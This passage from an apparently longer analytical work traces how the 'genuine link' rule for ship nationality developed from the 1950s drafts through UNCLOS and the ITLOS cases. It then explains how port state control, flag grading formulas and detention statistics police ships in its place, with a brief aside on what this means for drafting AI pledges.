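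Anthony Collins, then an Advocate General at the Court, advised in October 2024 that the European Commission had failed to prove that EU law requires a genuine link between a person and the state granting citizenship, according to the BBC's *Malta's golden passport scheme breaks EU law, top court rules*. The Court still ruled against Malta, but on other grounds. The official summary at the head of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission vs Malta* (2025) lists the treaty article on EU citizenship, the duty of sincere cooperation, mutual trust between member states, and the "commercialisation" of citizenship through naturalisation in exchange for predetermined payments. It does not mention a genuine link.

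The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Union citizenship* (2025), describes nationality as a relationship of solidarity, good faith and reciprocal rights and duties, and the last of these phrases is close to the wording of *Nottebohm*. *The Commission v Malta Judgment on Investor Citizenship*, a scholarly analysis, devotes a section to the genuine link. But in 1955 the International Court of Justice examined how closely one man's life was tied to Liechtenstein, and gave little weight to the taxes he had promised to pay, while the EU court objected to granting nationality in exchange for payment. That objection would not apply to a grandchild of emigrants who inherits Maltese nationality without ever having seen Malta.

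The Malta ruling also depends on EU law. A Maltese passport gives its holder the right to live and work in the other member states, so those states have to trust Malta's decisions about whom to naturalise. International law has no equivalent rule against selling a ship's nationality, and open registries routinely sell it.

### From ownership conditions to an undefined link

The International Law Commission was already working on the law of the sea when the Court decided *Nottebohm*. Churchill (2000) traces the development of the Commission's drafts in *The Meaning of the "Genuine Link" Requirement*. The ITF commissioned his study, but he quotes the drafts and reports the votes, and several of his findings do not help the unions' campaign.

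In 1951 the Commission's rapporteur, François, argued that a state could hardly regulate a ship properly if neither the crew nor the owners had any real connection with it. The Commission agreed that year on minimum conditions of ownership, and in 1955 it published a revised set as draft Article 5. States could register ships as they liked. For other states to recognise a ship's nationality, however, the ship had to belong to the flag state or be more than half owned by one of the following:

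- nationals of the flag state, or people legally domiciled and actually living there;
- a partnership in which most of the personally liable partners met the same description;
- a joint stock company formed under the flag state's law, with its registered office there.

The last condition would have allowed most flags of convenience. If the Piraeus family's company is a joint stock company with its registered office in the flag state, the bulk carrier satisfies the 1955 draft, even if every shareholder is Greek and nobody connected with the ship has ever visited that state. The 1951 version was somewhat stricter. It required a company to have either mostly local shareholders or its head office in the flag state, and a head office suggests that somebody works there. The Commission also considered requiring the captain and a share of the crew to be nationals of the flag state, but dropped the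 idea because some states had too few trained seafarers.

Most governments supported the 1955 draft, but the Netherlands doubted that detailed rules were possible and proposed requiring only a "genuine connection" between state and ship. The United Kingdom suggested making recognition conditional on the flag state effectively exercising jurisdiction and control over the ship.

In 1956 the Commission took an approach close to the Dutch one. It deleted the ownership conditions and wrote, in draft Article 29, that "for purposes of recognition" by other states there must be a genuine link between the state and the ship. It explained that national practices varied too much for a short list of criteria, and that a list could not prevent abuse. The second reason was fair, since an owner could easily form a company. Some members doubted the value of such an imprecise rule, but the majority "preferred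 a vague criterion to no criterion at all". The Commission still insisted that granting a flag could not be a mere administrative formality, because a state can control a ship only if there is a real relationship between them.

### What carried over from Nottebohm

Churchill has little doubt that the word "genuine" came from the 1955 *Nottebohm* judgment. But the treaty rule didn't adopt the test that gave the word its meaning there. Most of the factors the Court used, such as family ties, make no sense for a ship. Churchill therefore concludes that the judgment explains where the phrase "genuine link" came from but is almost no help in working out what it means for ships.

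Nationality also serves a different purpose for ships than for people. Gauci and Aquilina (2017), in *The Legal Fiction of a Genuine Link*, describe a ship's nationality as functional because it exists so that some state's law applies on board when the ship is outside every state's territory. The Court asked whether a person belonged to a state, but for a ship it is more useful to ask whether the flag state has the means to inspect it, discipline its officers and make its owner pay for repairs. A genuine-link rule for ships could have been based on that question, roughly as Britain proposed.

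Refusing recognition also has harsher effects at sea. When Guatemala rejected Nottebohm's new nationality, nobody doubted that Guatemalan law applied to him in Guatemala. But if other states refuse to recognise a ship's only flag, the ship may count as stateless, and Gauci and Aquilina note that under customary law an unregistered ship on the high seas is subject to the jurisdiction of all states. The crew, the cargo owners and the bank holding the mortgage would all be affected.

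### The Geneva conference of 1958

The Commission's draft went to a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1958. Traditional maritime states such as Norway, France and the Netherlands considered the genuine link essential and wanted to define it in more detail. Liberia and Panama opposed the requirement or thought it too vague, as did the United States and Greece, whose shipowners used foreign flags heavily. Guatemala was also an opponent, although three years earlier it had won the Nottebohm case, in which the court stressed the importance of real connections.

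The argument centred on the words about recognition, which Liberia, Panama, the United States and West Germany criticised as uncertain. They asked how, if each state could set its own conditions for registering ships, other states could refuse to recognise the result, especially under a test that nobody had defined. They also asked what would follow from a refusal, including whether the ship would be stateless and whether a foreign warship could board it.

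In committee, Liberia's proposal to delete the words lost by 39 votes to 13, with six abstentions. A second attempt succeeded in the full conference, which began work on the committee's report on 23 April, according to the United Nations index of its meetings. Churchill, citing the official record, reports that 30 states voted for deletion and 15 against, with 17 abstentions. (Anderson gives the vote as 15-30-17, which agrees if Anderson is counting votes for keeping the words first.) Between the two votes, support for keeping the words fell from 39 states to 15.

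The conference made one addition, which Italy proposed and France supplemented. After the genuine-link requirement, it added that "in particular" the flag state must effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The committee approved this by 34 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and even Liberia was in favour. The article as a whole then passed unanimously and became Article 5 of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas.

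The two camps could agree because they understood the addition differently. The traditional maritime states saw effective control as a necessary part of the genuine link, so on their reading a state that did not control a ship had no genuine link with it. The open registries saw control as a separate duty that began once the ship was registered. On that reading, a lax registry would be breaching its duty, but its ships would keep their nationality.

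### How UNCLOS divided the sentence

The drafters of UNCLOS in 1982 kept the genuine link but moved the words on control to another article. The successive texts compare as follows:

| Text | Connection required | Recognition by other states | Flag state's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 draft, Article 5 | State ownership, or majority ownership by listed persons or companies | Depends on meeting the ownership conditions | Not in this article |
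| 1956 draft, Article 29 | An undefined genuine link | Depends on the link | Not in this article |
| 1958 Convention, Article 5 | An undefined genuine link | Not mentioned | Joined to the link by "in particular" |
| 1982 UNCLOS, Article 91 | An undefined genuine link | Not mentioned | A separate duty, in Article 94 |

The 1956 change removed a condition that officials could check. Under the 1955 draft, a French harbour master could have used the ownership papers to work out whether France had to recognise a ship's flag. Under the 1956 draft, he would have had to judge whether the ship's link to its flag state was genuine. If he decided it was not, France could still have refused recognition on that ground.

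After the 1958 vote, France could no longer point to any words in the treaty that allowed a state to refuse to recognize a ship's nationality. The treaty still said that a genuine link "must exist", but no longer said what happened if it did not. Liberia soon argued before the International Court that the deletion left other states with no right to question a ship's nationality. That argument goes further than the text, because removing a permission to refuse recognition does not create a duty to grant it. But a state that wanted to refuse now needed another legal basis.

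The 1982 convention split the 1958 rule between two articles, in what looks like an editorial change. Article 91 repeats the 1958 wording almost exactly, up to the genuine link, and the duty of effective control moved to the start of Article 94, ahead of more specific duties. This strengthened the law in one respect, because the 1958 article said much less about what control involves. But it also removed the words "in particular", and with them the treaty's only indication of what a genuine link might consist of. That made it easier for the open registries to defend their reading, under which a state that never inspects its ships violates Article 94 but not Article 91, which concerns registration.

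Churchill rejects the extreme version of this reading. He argues that registration creates a link but does not alone make it genuine. A state may choose how to ensure a genuine link, for example through rules on owners or crew. One of the main ways is to show that it can control the ship, which requires having surveyors and other staff in place when it grants the flag. In his view, a flag state without a genuine link is not entitled to exercise diplomatic protection for the ship, the consequence Liechtenstein faced in 1955. Churchill admits that neither states nor writers agree on these points, and later courts have mostly given the link less force than he does.

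The shadow fleet has revived the question of recognition. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that other states may refuse to recognise "flags of deceit", meaning flag states that knowingly help ships to operate undetected. The argument rests on other states' need to protect their own rights from ships that the flag state is unwilling to control. This ground is narrower than the clause deleted in 1958, which would have let states refuse recognition to any ship without a genuine link, however well its flag state supervised it.

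## Why the genuine-link rule did not restrict open registries

After the 1958 conference, international judges considered the undefined genuine-link rule in 1960, 1999 and 2014, and diplomats tried to define it in 1986. None of these episodes forced an open registry to turn away a ship.

### The 1960 dispute over committee seats

The Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization, which later became the IMO, had a Maritime Safety Committee of fourteen members. The organization's founding treaty reserved at least eight of the seats for "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia had the third-largest registered tonnage in the world and Panama the eighth-largest, but the member states elected neither to these seats. As Churchill recounts, the International Court of Justice then had to advise whether the member states had set up the committee lawfully.

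Liberia clearly qualified for a seat if "ship-owning" referred to ships on a country's register, but had little claim to one if it referred to ships that the country's own nationals owned. The Netherlands argued that registration alone did not create a genuine link, and that Liberia and Panama had none with their ships because their laws lacked the usual rules on where shipowning companies were incorporated or who managed them. Norway argued that the link consisted of many connections, of which only effective control was indispensable. Liberia denied that the genuine link was part of customary law. It also presented the seat as a duty, calling membership "an assumption of responsibility" (quoted in Cavalcanti de Mello Filho).

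The Court advised, by nine votes to five, that the members had not constituted the committee validly. It held that "ship-owning" referred to registered tonnage, because other articles of the treaty and the members' practice supported that reading, and because registered tonnage was much easier to apply than beneficial ownership. It considered the genuine link irrelevant to the question. Judge Moreno Quintana dissented, writing that owning a merchant fleet was an economic reality that a register entry could not create.

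The Court was interpreting one phrase in one treaty and did not find that Liberia had a genuine link with its ships. But the opinion gave states with large open registries a claim to seats on the organisation's safety committee, whoever owned the ships.

### The 1986 convention on registration

Developing countries without open registries made the next attempt. They expected stricter registration rules to drive ships out of Liberia and Panama and into their own fleets. In 1974 UNCTAD's shipping committee took up the economic side of the genuine link. In 1978 a working group named three elements as particularly relevant: the fleet's contribution to the flag state's economy, jobs for the state's nationals, and beneficial ownership by those nationals.

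A diplomatic conference followed in three sessions between July 1984 and February 1986. The developing countries wanted a ship's owner, operator, manager and crew all to be nationals of the flag state. The developed countries had been the rule's main supporters in 1958. But more and more of their shipowners had since moved to open registries, and these countries now wanted to require only effective control. The open registries opposed any limit on their freedom to set conditions. The conference settled on a nationality requirement for either the owners or the crew.

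UNCTAD's *United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships* (1986) contains three main requirements:

- **Ownership.** The flag state's law must include "appropriate provisions" for its nationals to take part in owning its ships. The state sets the level, which should be sufficient for it to control the ships effectively.
- **Crew.** A "satisfactory part" of the officers and crew must be nationals or permanent residents. The state may take into account how many qualified seafarers it has and whether its ships can run profitably, and it may apply the rule to a whole fleet instead of to each ship.
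- **Management.** The shipowning company must be established in the flag state or have its principal place of business there. Otherwise it must appoint a local representative, which can itself be a company.

Under the 1986 UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships, a state has to meet the management requirement and either the ownership or the manning requirement. It also needs a competent maritime administration and a register that identifies owners and operators.

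The Piraeus family's bulk carrier would probably meet the convention's requirements. The convention defines the owner as the person or company recorded in the register, so the owner is the family's Marshall Islands company, not the family itself. If the Marshall Islands chose the ownership option and treated a local company as a national, as Liberia does, it could keep the ship on its register. The convention doesn't define how much local ownership gives a state enough control over a ship, though a critic could argue that such a law does not give enough.

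The 1986 United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships could enter into force only after at least 40 states with a combined 25% or more of the world's tonnage had joined. By the end of 1999, eleven states had ratified it, including Bulgaria, Ghana and Mexico, and their combined share was about 1.4%. None was an open registry or a traditional maritime state. The legal database i-law still lists the convention as not in force.

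The tonnage condition made the treaty's entry into force depend mostly on the states with the least reason to ratify it. In 2025, the ten largest open registries had 55% of the world fleet. Without them, the treaty would need ratification by states with more than half of the remaining tonnage, and many of those states have shipowners who use foreign flags. The vague text probably also discouraged ratification, since a government that wanted to change the industry would have gained little by it.

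### The *Saiga* and the right to refuse a flag

The *Saiga* was a tanker that sold gas oil to fishing vessels off West Africa. It flew the flag of a Caribbean state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but its owner was Cypriot, its manager was in Glasgow, its charterer was in Geneva and its crew was Ukrainian. On 27 October 1997 it refuelled three fishing vessels about 22 nautical miles from a Guinean island. The next morning Guinean patrol boats attacked and arrested it as it drifted south of Guinea's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles wide in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. Guinea unloaded more than 4,900 tonnes of gas oil and prosecuted the captain for smuggling. An appeal court gave him a suspended six-month prison sentence and a fine of over 15 billion Guinean francs, according to the 1999 judgment of the International Tribunal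 for the Law of the Sea (*Navire « SAIGA » (No. 2)*, French text).

Saint Vincent took the case to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court that UNCLOS created. Guinea first objected that the ship had no valid registration at the time of the arrest, because its provisional certificate had expired in September and Saint Vincent did not issue the permanent one until late November. The Tribunal rejected the objection, partly because Guinea had raised no doubts about the ship's nationality until October 1998. In the *Nottebohm* case, by contrast, Guatemala could still object after stamping a visa.

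Guinea's other objection was that the ship had no genuine link to Saint Vincent. It argued that a flag state cannot perform its duties without legal authority over the ship's owner or operator, and that Saint Vincent had no such authority. Guinea concluded that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality.

In *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999), ITLOS asked whether the lack of a genuine link would allow Guinea to refuse to recognise a ship's nationality. The wording of Article 91 did not settle the question, and the Tribunal then relied on the 1958 conference's deletion of the words on recognition. Under Article 94(6), a state that sees poor control of a ship may report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate and, "if appropriate", correct the problem. The Tribunal found nothing in Article 94 that also allowed the complaining state to reject the flag. It concluded that the genuine-link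 requirement exists to make flag states perform their duties better, not to give other states a ground for challenging a registration. It rejected Guinea's objection by eighteen votes to two.

The Tribunal devoted one sentence to whether the *Saiga* had a genuine link with Saint Vincent, and found Guinea's evidence insufficient. Saint Vincent had pointed to a local company that represented the owner, its own supervision of the ship under the IMO's safety and pollution conventions, and surveys by classification societies at least once a year. Almost any established open registry could offer the same evidence. The judgment also seems to put the burden of proof on the state that denies the link.

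Churchill accepts that the drafting history can support the Tribunal's conclusion, but rejects its argument from Article 94(6). That paragraph limits what a state can do about poor control of a ship, whereas the genuine-link requirement comes from Article 91, on nationality. He also argues that the requirement is pointless if a missing link has no consequences.

The European Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in the *Poulsen* case of 1992. Danish authorities had brought a prosecution over salmon that a ship had allegedly caught in breach of European rules. The ship was registered in Panama, but its beneficial owners and crew were Danish. The court held that a member state could not treat it as a member state's ship, even if registration was its only connection with Panama.

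### The *Virginia G* and the duty after registration

On 21 August 2009, Guinea-Bissau arrested the *Virginia G*, a Panamanian-flagged tanker, for refuelling foreign fishing vessels in its exclusive economic zone. Six days later it confiscated the ship and its gas oil, according to ITLOS's press release *Judgment in the M/V "Virginia G" Case (Panama/Guinea-Bissau)* (2014). When Panama sued, Guinea-Bissau argued that it did not have to recognise the right of a ship to navigate in its zone if the ship had no genuine link to its flag state.

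The Tribunal again disagreed, holding that the genuine link is not a condition a state must satisfy before it grants its flag. Heidar (2026) explains in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* that the requirement means a flag state must exercise effective jurisdiction and control "once a ship is registered". According to the lawyers García-Gallardo and Mizzi (2015), the Tribunal also found that the *Virginia G* had a genuine link with Panama, and that Panama could claim on behalf of everyone with an interest in the ship, whatever their nationality. The American Society of International Law reported that Guinea-Bissau had breached UNCLOS by confiscating the ship and its fuel and by failing to notify Panama.

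Liechtenstein could not protect its own citizen because his ties to it were too slight, but Panama could protect foreigners whose only tie to it was the ship. This protection makes the flag valuable to owners. In May 2026 a special chamber of the Tribunal ruled for the Marshall Islands over the *Heroic Idun*, an oil tanker that Equatorial Guinea had intercepted in another country's zone and detained for 92 days. It ordered Equatorial Guinea to repay a €2 million fine and pay more than $12 million in further damages, according to *ITLOS Ruling* (Gunn and Cyrson, 2026). Gunn and Cyrson work for a law firm with shipping clients and welcome the ruling, but they are surely right that it protects open registries as much as any other flag state.

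The Tribunal reads the genuine link as adding very little to the duties in Article 94, because a flag state meets the requirement by supervising its ships. Another state that doubts the supervision can complain to the flag state or, with some exceptions, sue it under UNCLOS's compulsory dispute settlement provisions. But a flag state is not automatically responsible for what its ships do. In a 2015 opinion on illegal fishing, the Tribunal described the flag state's duty as due diligence, which means taking the necessary measures to prevent violations without guaranteeing success. A flag state with decent laws, inspections and paperwork could therefore defend itself well even after a serious accident.

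### Whether one repair would have been enough

The genuine-link rule failed for four reasons: the treaties did not define the link, they attached no consequence to its absence, other states had no right to refuse recognition, and states that gained from open registries opposed anything stronger. Governments drafting AI pledges could easily copy the phrase "genuine link" into an agreement, add a definition and assume they had fixed the problem, but a definition would address only the first of these reasons.

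If UNCLOS had defined the genuine link strictly, as majority beneficial ownership by residents of the flag state, the Piraeus family's ship would clearly have no such link with the Marshall Islands. But on the Tribunal's reading, other governments would still have to accept the ship's flag and could only complain to the Marshall Islands government.

A strict definition works better when the state that keeps the register wants to apply it. In the 1980s Spanish fishing firms formed British companies, registered their boats as British and fished against Britain's quotas. Britain responded with a 1988 law that required a company owning a fishing boat to have at least 75% of its shares and its directors British and resident in Britain. It also required the owners to manage the boat from there. The law threatened the practice because Britain controlled the register and wanted the boats off it,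 which Liberia would not. (Britain also argued that the genuine-link rule required these conditions. The European Court of Justice did not accept this as a reason to depart from European law.)

Governments also struggled to agree on a definition of a genuine link. In 1993 experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization drafted one for fishing vessels alone, based on who the vessel's beneficial owners were and where its activities were actually controlled. Governments dropped it from the final agreement because they feared a "legal quagmire".

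The treaty could have left the link undefined but set a penalty for its absence, such as Churchill's suggestion that the flag state lose the right to bring claims for the ship. The other side would still have had to prove the absence of something that no treaty defines, which Guinea failed to do. The penalty would also not have affected most owners' choice of flag, because few ships ever need a government to sue on their behalf. A harsher penalty, such as a fine on the flag state, would have required an institution with the power to impose it.

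Restoring the right to refuse recognition would have done more, because a single government could then have acted without the flag state's consent. But with no definition, France and Japan could reach opposite conclusions about the same ship, and its owner would not know in advance which ports would recognize its flag. Many governments would also hesitate to use the right, because most of the world fleet has a foreign flag and rejecting such flags in general would disrupt their own trade and often hurt their own shipowners. Guinea and Guinea-Bissau each invoked the missing link only in court, to defend its seizure of a single tanker.

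Opposition differs from the other three causes because it helps to explain them. It came from open registries and from states whose shipowners used foreign flags. If the opposition had disappeared but the treaties had stayed the same, nothing would have changed for an individual ship, because governments would still have had to write a better rule.

Even if every existing open registry had accepted a better rule, a new one could have opened in a state outside the treaty, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Piraeus family could then have moved its ship there at little cost. To prevent this, the treaty's members would have needed the right to refuse the new flag, or some other way to discourage shipowners from using it. A definition that port officials could check, combined with a right of refusal that the main trading states were willing to use, would probably have been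 enough. The 1955 draft came closest to that combination, apart from its weak company test.

### What the Tribunal has not decided

Tomas Heidar, the Tribunal's President, takes a narrower view of its two judgments than many critics do. In his April 2026 speech, he pointed out that both cases raised the question of whether one state may disregard a ship's nationality because it has decided for itself that no genuine link exists. The Tribunal said no, and did not have to decide whether a missing link has other consequences. It has also never dealt with a flag state that registers a ship and then proves unable or unwilling to control it. Heidar considers the judgments compatible with requiring a flag state to have the capacity to control its ships.

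This leaves some room for a future case, but a judge's speech does not bind the Tribunal, and Heidar did not say what the other consequences might be. One could be the loss of diplomatic protection, though that would be hard to reconcile with the *Saiga* case, where the Tribunal let Saint Vincent's claim go ahead after holding that a missing link would not have justified Guinea's objection.

### Refusing flags whose state is unwilling to control its ships

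Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that the debate has focused on the wrong test, because an owner's nationality is a poor guide to whether the flag state can control the ship. A registry today can exercise control through a few offices in shipping centres, classification societies, cooperation with other states and its power to strike off bad ships, as the Marshall Islands does. Supporters of the genuine link assumed that a small state could not control foreign-owned ships. That seemed plausible in the 1950s, when control appeared to require ports, consulates and perhaps a navy.

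He would ask instead whether the flag state is willing to control its ships. A flag state's exclusive authority over its ships at sea comes with a duty to stop those ships from violating other states' rights. If it deliberately shelters ships that break the rules, other states may refuse to recognise its exclusive jurisdiction and act against the ships to protect their own rights. On this view, the registration stays valid and the ship keeps its nationality. He thinks the Tribunal confused this kind of refusal with a challenge to the registration.

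He also questions the Tribunal's use of the 1958 deletion. In the full conference, El Salvador proposed removing the words on recognition because they seemed to infringe state sovereignty, and no other delegation commented on the provision. This weakens the inference that the conference meant to forbid every refusal of recognition, but it does not show that the conference meant to allow refusal.

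His historical examples support him less well than he suggests. In the 1820s Britain authorised the seizure of armed Greek merchant vessels that Greece was failing to restrain, and in 1854 France refused to recognise a Swiss maritime flag because a landlocked state could not control or protect its ships. In both cases the problem was the state's inability to act, and the British order even described the Greek authorities as possibly willing but unable. These precedents therefore fit the test he wants to replace.

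The more recent *Norstar* judgment is another obstacle. The case concerned a Panamanian tanker that refuelled yachts on the high seas, and the Tribunal held that only the flag state may subject a foreign ship's activities there to its jurisdiction, unless a treaty expressly provides an exception. UNCLOS has exceptions for pirates and stateless ships, among others, but no express one for an unwilling flag state. A government that boarded a tanker on Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's theory would be taking a real legal risk, and the *Heroic Idun* award gives some idea of the cost of losing.

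It would also have to prove the flag state's intent, which he acknowledges is the main practical difficulty. Gabon is one of his clearer examples. In 2018 it authorised a company in the United Arab Emirates to run its registry, which became the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage as shadow-fleet tankers joined. The European Union and the United Kingdom sanctioned the company in July 2025, but the registry seemed to carry on as before. The Comoros, which also had links to the shadow fleet, instead returned registration from private agents to the government, which looks more like a state trying to regain control of its registry.

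Governments may not know what their registries are doing. Around 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined the Cook Islands registry in 2024, yet the government expected only about NZ$66,000 a year from the registry, too little to be a likely motive for sheltering them. A state is legally responsible for a company that runs its registry with valid authority, but that doesn't prove that its ministers intended to protect the ships. Nor does Cavalcanti de Mello Filho claim that a flag state is unwilling merely because it is careless. He therefore advises governments to report the facts under Article 94(6) first, and to raise the matter with diplomats and senior officials as well as with the maritime administration. These steps take time, and if the owner moves the tanker to another flag in the meantime, the complaining government has to start again with a different state.

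## How ports, insurers and cargo buyers police ships instead

Under a system known as port state control, port officials can avoid the problem of ships changing flag by dealing with the ship itself. A foreign ship in port is on the port state's territory, and its owner chose to send it there, so the port state can inspect it and detain it until it meets international standards. Inspectors don't have to reject a Liberian ship's nationality or decide whether its link with Liberia is genuine.

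### From port call to ban

Maritime authorities work in regional groups because, if only one port inspected strictly, bad ships would mostly move to a neighbouring port. European authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MOU) in 1982, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany. The group now has 28 members, including Canada, although Russia has been suspended since May 2022. The Tokyo MOU, its equivalent for Asia and the Pacific, began work in 1994 and has 22 members. Seven other regional groups cover much of the remaining coastline, and the United States Coast Guard runs its own programme.

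Suppose the Piraeus family's bulk carrier is due in Rotterdam. Dutch inspectors look it up in THETIS, a database that holds reports of earlier inspections in the region and classes each ship as high, standard or low risk. A ship with five or more risk points is high-risk, according to BIMCO's *The Inspection Regime on Paris MoU* (2018). Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* sets the inspection interval at 5 to 6 months for high-risk ships, 10 to 12 for standard-risk ships and 24 to 36 for low-risk ships.

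A ship's risk class depends partly on the records of its flag and of the company that manages it. UK P&I Club's *New Inspection Regime* (2010) explains that the Paris group compares the deficiencies and detentions of a company's whole fleet over 36 months with the regional average. If a company manages six ships badly under five flags, all six count against it.

Most inspections find something wrong, but few lead to detention. In 2025, inspectors in the Paris MoU region carried out 16,474 inspections and found at least one deficiency in 9,879 of them, according to the MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Fire safety accounted for 16.8% of all deficiencies, and faulty fire doors and similar openings for 3.1%. Inspectors detained ships 688 times, in 4.18% of inspections. A detained ship can't leave until it can sail without danger to the people aboard or an unreasonable threat to the sea.

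If a ship can't be repaired where it is, the inspectors may let it sail to a repair yard. Ships that never arrive at the yard, or that inspectors detain repeatedly, can be banned from every port in the region, and each further ban lasts longer. The Paris group issued 45 bans in 2023–2025: 33 for multiple detentions, 11 for failing to call at the repair yard and one for leaving port while under detention. Ships flagged in Panama received seven, more than any other flag's ships, though Panama also has one of the largest fleets.

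Section 2.4 of the Paris agreement also requires port authorities to give "no more favourable treatment" to ships from states that have not joined a safety convention (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1996). If a state that had ratified none of these conventions opened a registry, its ships would face the same fire-safety rules in Rotterdam as Norwegian ships. A port authority can apply only the conventions its own state has joined, but it does not need the flag state's consent.

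### The formula for grading flags

Each year the Paris group puts every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list. It can't simply rank flags by detention rate, because two detentions in 30 inspections may be bad luck, while 400 in 6,000 are not. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives two limits, which depend on the number of inspections, *N*, and an allowable detention rate, *p*, of 7%:

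Black limit = *Np* + 0.5 + 1.645√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

White limit = *Np* − 0.5 − 1.645√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

*Np* is the number of detentions expected if each inspection had a 7% chance of ending in detention. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the count from *Np*. Multiplying it by 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.5 adjusts for detentions being whole numbers. A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, a flag with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list.

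With 1,000 inspections, *Np* is 70 and the square root is 8.07, so the limits are 83.8 and 56.2. A flag with 84 or more detentions is black and one with 56 or fewer is white. With 100 inspections, the limits are 11.7 and 2.3, so a flag with 12 or more detentions is black and one with two or fewer is white. The grey band is much wider for small fleets as a percentage of inspections.

The group also ranks flags within each list by recalculating the limits with *p* raised or lowered in steps of three percentage points. The number of steps gives an "excess factor", and a factor of four or more means very high risk. The current lists took effect in July 2026 and have 40 white, 19 grey and 10 black flags. Cameroon has the worst score, at 7.14.

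A white grade matters commercially, and registries work to keep it, because a ship can be rated low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and the flag state has undergone an IMO audit. The Faroe Islands had eight detentions in 225 inspections, and a ninth would have made the flag grey under the formula. The Faroese Maritime Authority has increased its own inspections to reverse the trend, according to its *Faroe Islands remain on the Paris MoU White list* (2026).

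Panama's recent change of grade shows how the three-year window works. Paris MoU's *Grey list* (2025) records 390 detentions of Panama's ships in 5,854 inspections in 2022–2024. This was above the white-list limit of 377, so Panama was on the grey list. In 2023–2025 it had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections, below the limit of 369, and returned to the white list. Ship Management International's *Panama returns to Paris MoU White List through stronger maritime governance* reports that the country's maritime authority credits a sustained safety strategy. But Panama's detention rate rose slightly in the latest year, from 5.2% to 5.4%. Panama changed lists because the window no longer included 2022, when about 7.7% of inspections led to detention (calculated by subtraction). Its record did improve, but mostly before 2025.

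A large flag can also have an above-average detention rate and still be on the white list, because flags are graded against a 7% rate and the average in 2025 was 4.18%. Liberia (4.7% in 2025) and Panama are both on the list with above-average rates. The Paris group plans to introduce a new grading method in July 2027, and the Tokyo group plans to adopt a matching one in January 2028.

### How the open registries score

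This table covers 2023–2025. The Tokyo group uses the same 7% yardstick but now calls its white, grey and black lists high, medium and low performance. Its grades come from Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

| Flag | Paris inspections | Paris detentions | Paris rate | Paris list | Tokyo list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White | High |
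| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White | High |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White | High |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White | High |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White | High |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White | High |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | Grey | Low |
| Vanuatu | 339 | 48 | 14.2% | Black | Medium |
| Viet Nam | 44 | 9 | 20.5% | Black | High |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black | Low |
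| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black | Low |

Open registries differ from one another much more than the best of them differ from the traditional maritime states. Inspectors detain Maltese and Greek ships at the same rate, and ships registered in the Comoros about eight times as often. The ten flags on the Paris black list accounted for about 5% of inspections and 20% of detentions. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together accounted for 35% of inspections and 39% of detentions, so they were only slightly worse than average.

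These rates don't directly measure how well a flag state supervises its ships. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, and detention rates also vary by ship type. In 2025 Paris inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections and container ships in 2.0%. A flag with many old coastal freighters will look bad even if its surveyors are diligent.

The two regions can also grade the same flag differently. In 2022–2024 Panama was on the Paris grey list but the Tokyo white list. The Tokyo MOU counted 995 detentions in 23,356 inspections, far below the limit of 1,570 for its white list. Both regions now give Panama their top grade. Viet Nam is still on the Paris black list and the Tokyo high-performance list, though the Paris grade is based on only 44 inspections.

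Port authorities detain ships at very different rates, even within a region. In 2025 China detained ships in 7.0% of its inspections and accounted for more than half of all detentions in the Tokyo region. Viet Nam detained three ships in 3,076 inspections, or about 0.1%. The mix of ships explains little of this difference, because high-risk ships made up 49% of China's inspections and 44% of Viet Nam's. The owner of a ship that might fail inspection can therefore gain as much from choosing lenient ports as from choosing a lenient flag.

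The International Chamber of Shipping's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025/2026* (2026) rates the large registries more favourably, with none receiving more than one possible negative mark. Panama's was presumably for being grey-listed by the Paris MoU, since the table used the older lists. But seven of the table's 19 criteria are about ratifying treaties, which the Chamber warns does not prove enforcement. Another is the average age of the fleet, on which 90% of the listed flags pass automatically. The table is better at identifying registries that neglect the basics than at separating good ones from mediocre ones.

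### Whether inspection makes ships safer

Detention rates show which ships fail inspections, but accidents are a better test of safety. *Flag States and Safety* (Alderton and Winchester, 2002) compared casualty rates by flag for 1997–1999. Flags of convenience did worse as a group, but their rates varied widely, and newer registries tended to be the worst.

*On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used 4,080 records from Sweden's maritime authority for 1996–2001 and found that ships had about 63% fewer deficiencies at their next inspection. Some of that fall may be chance, since a ship with an unusually bad result will tend to do better next time. Owners may also repair only what they expect inspectors to check. Knapp and Franses (2007) studied accidents, which matter more than deficiencies. They matched inspections with casualties and estimated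 that each inspection reduced the probability of a very serious accident by roughly 5%.

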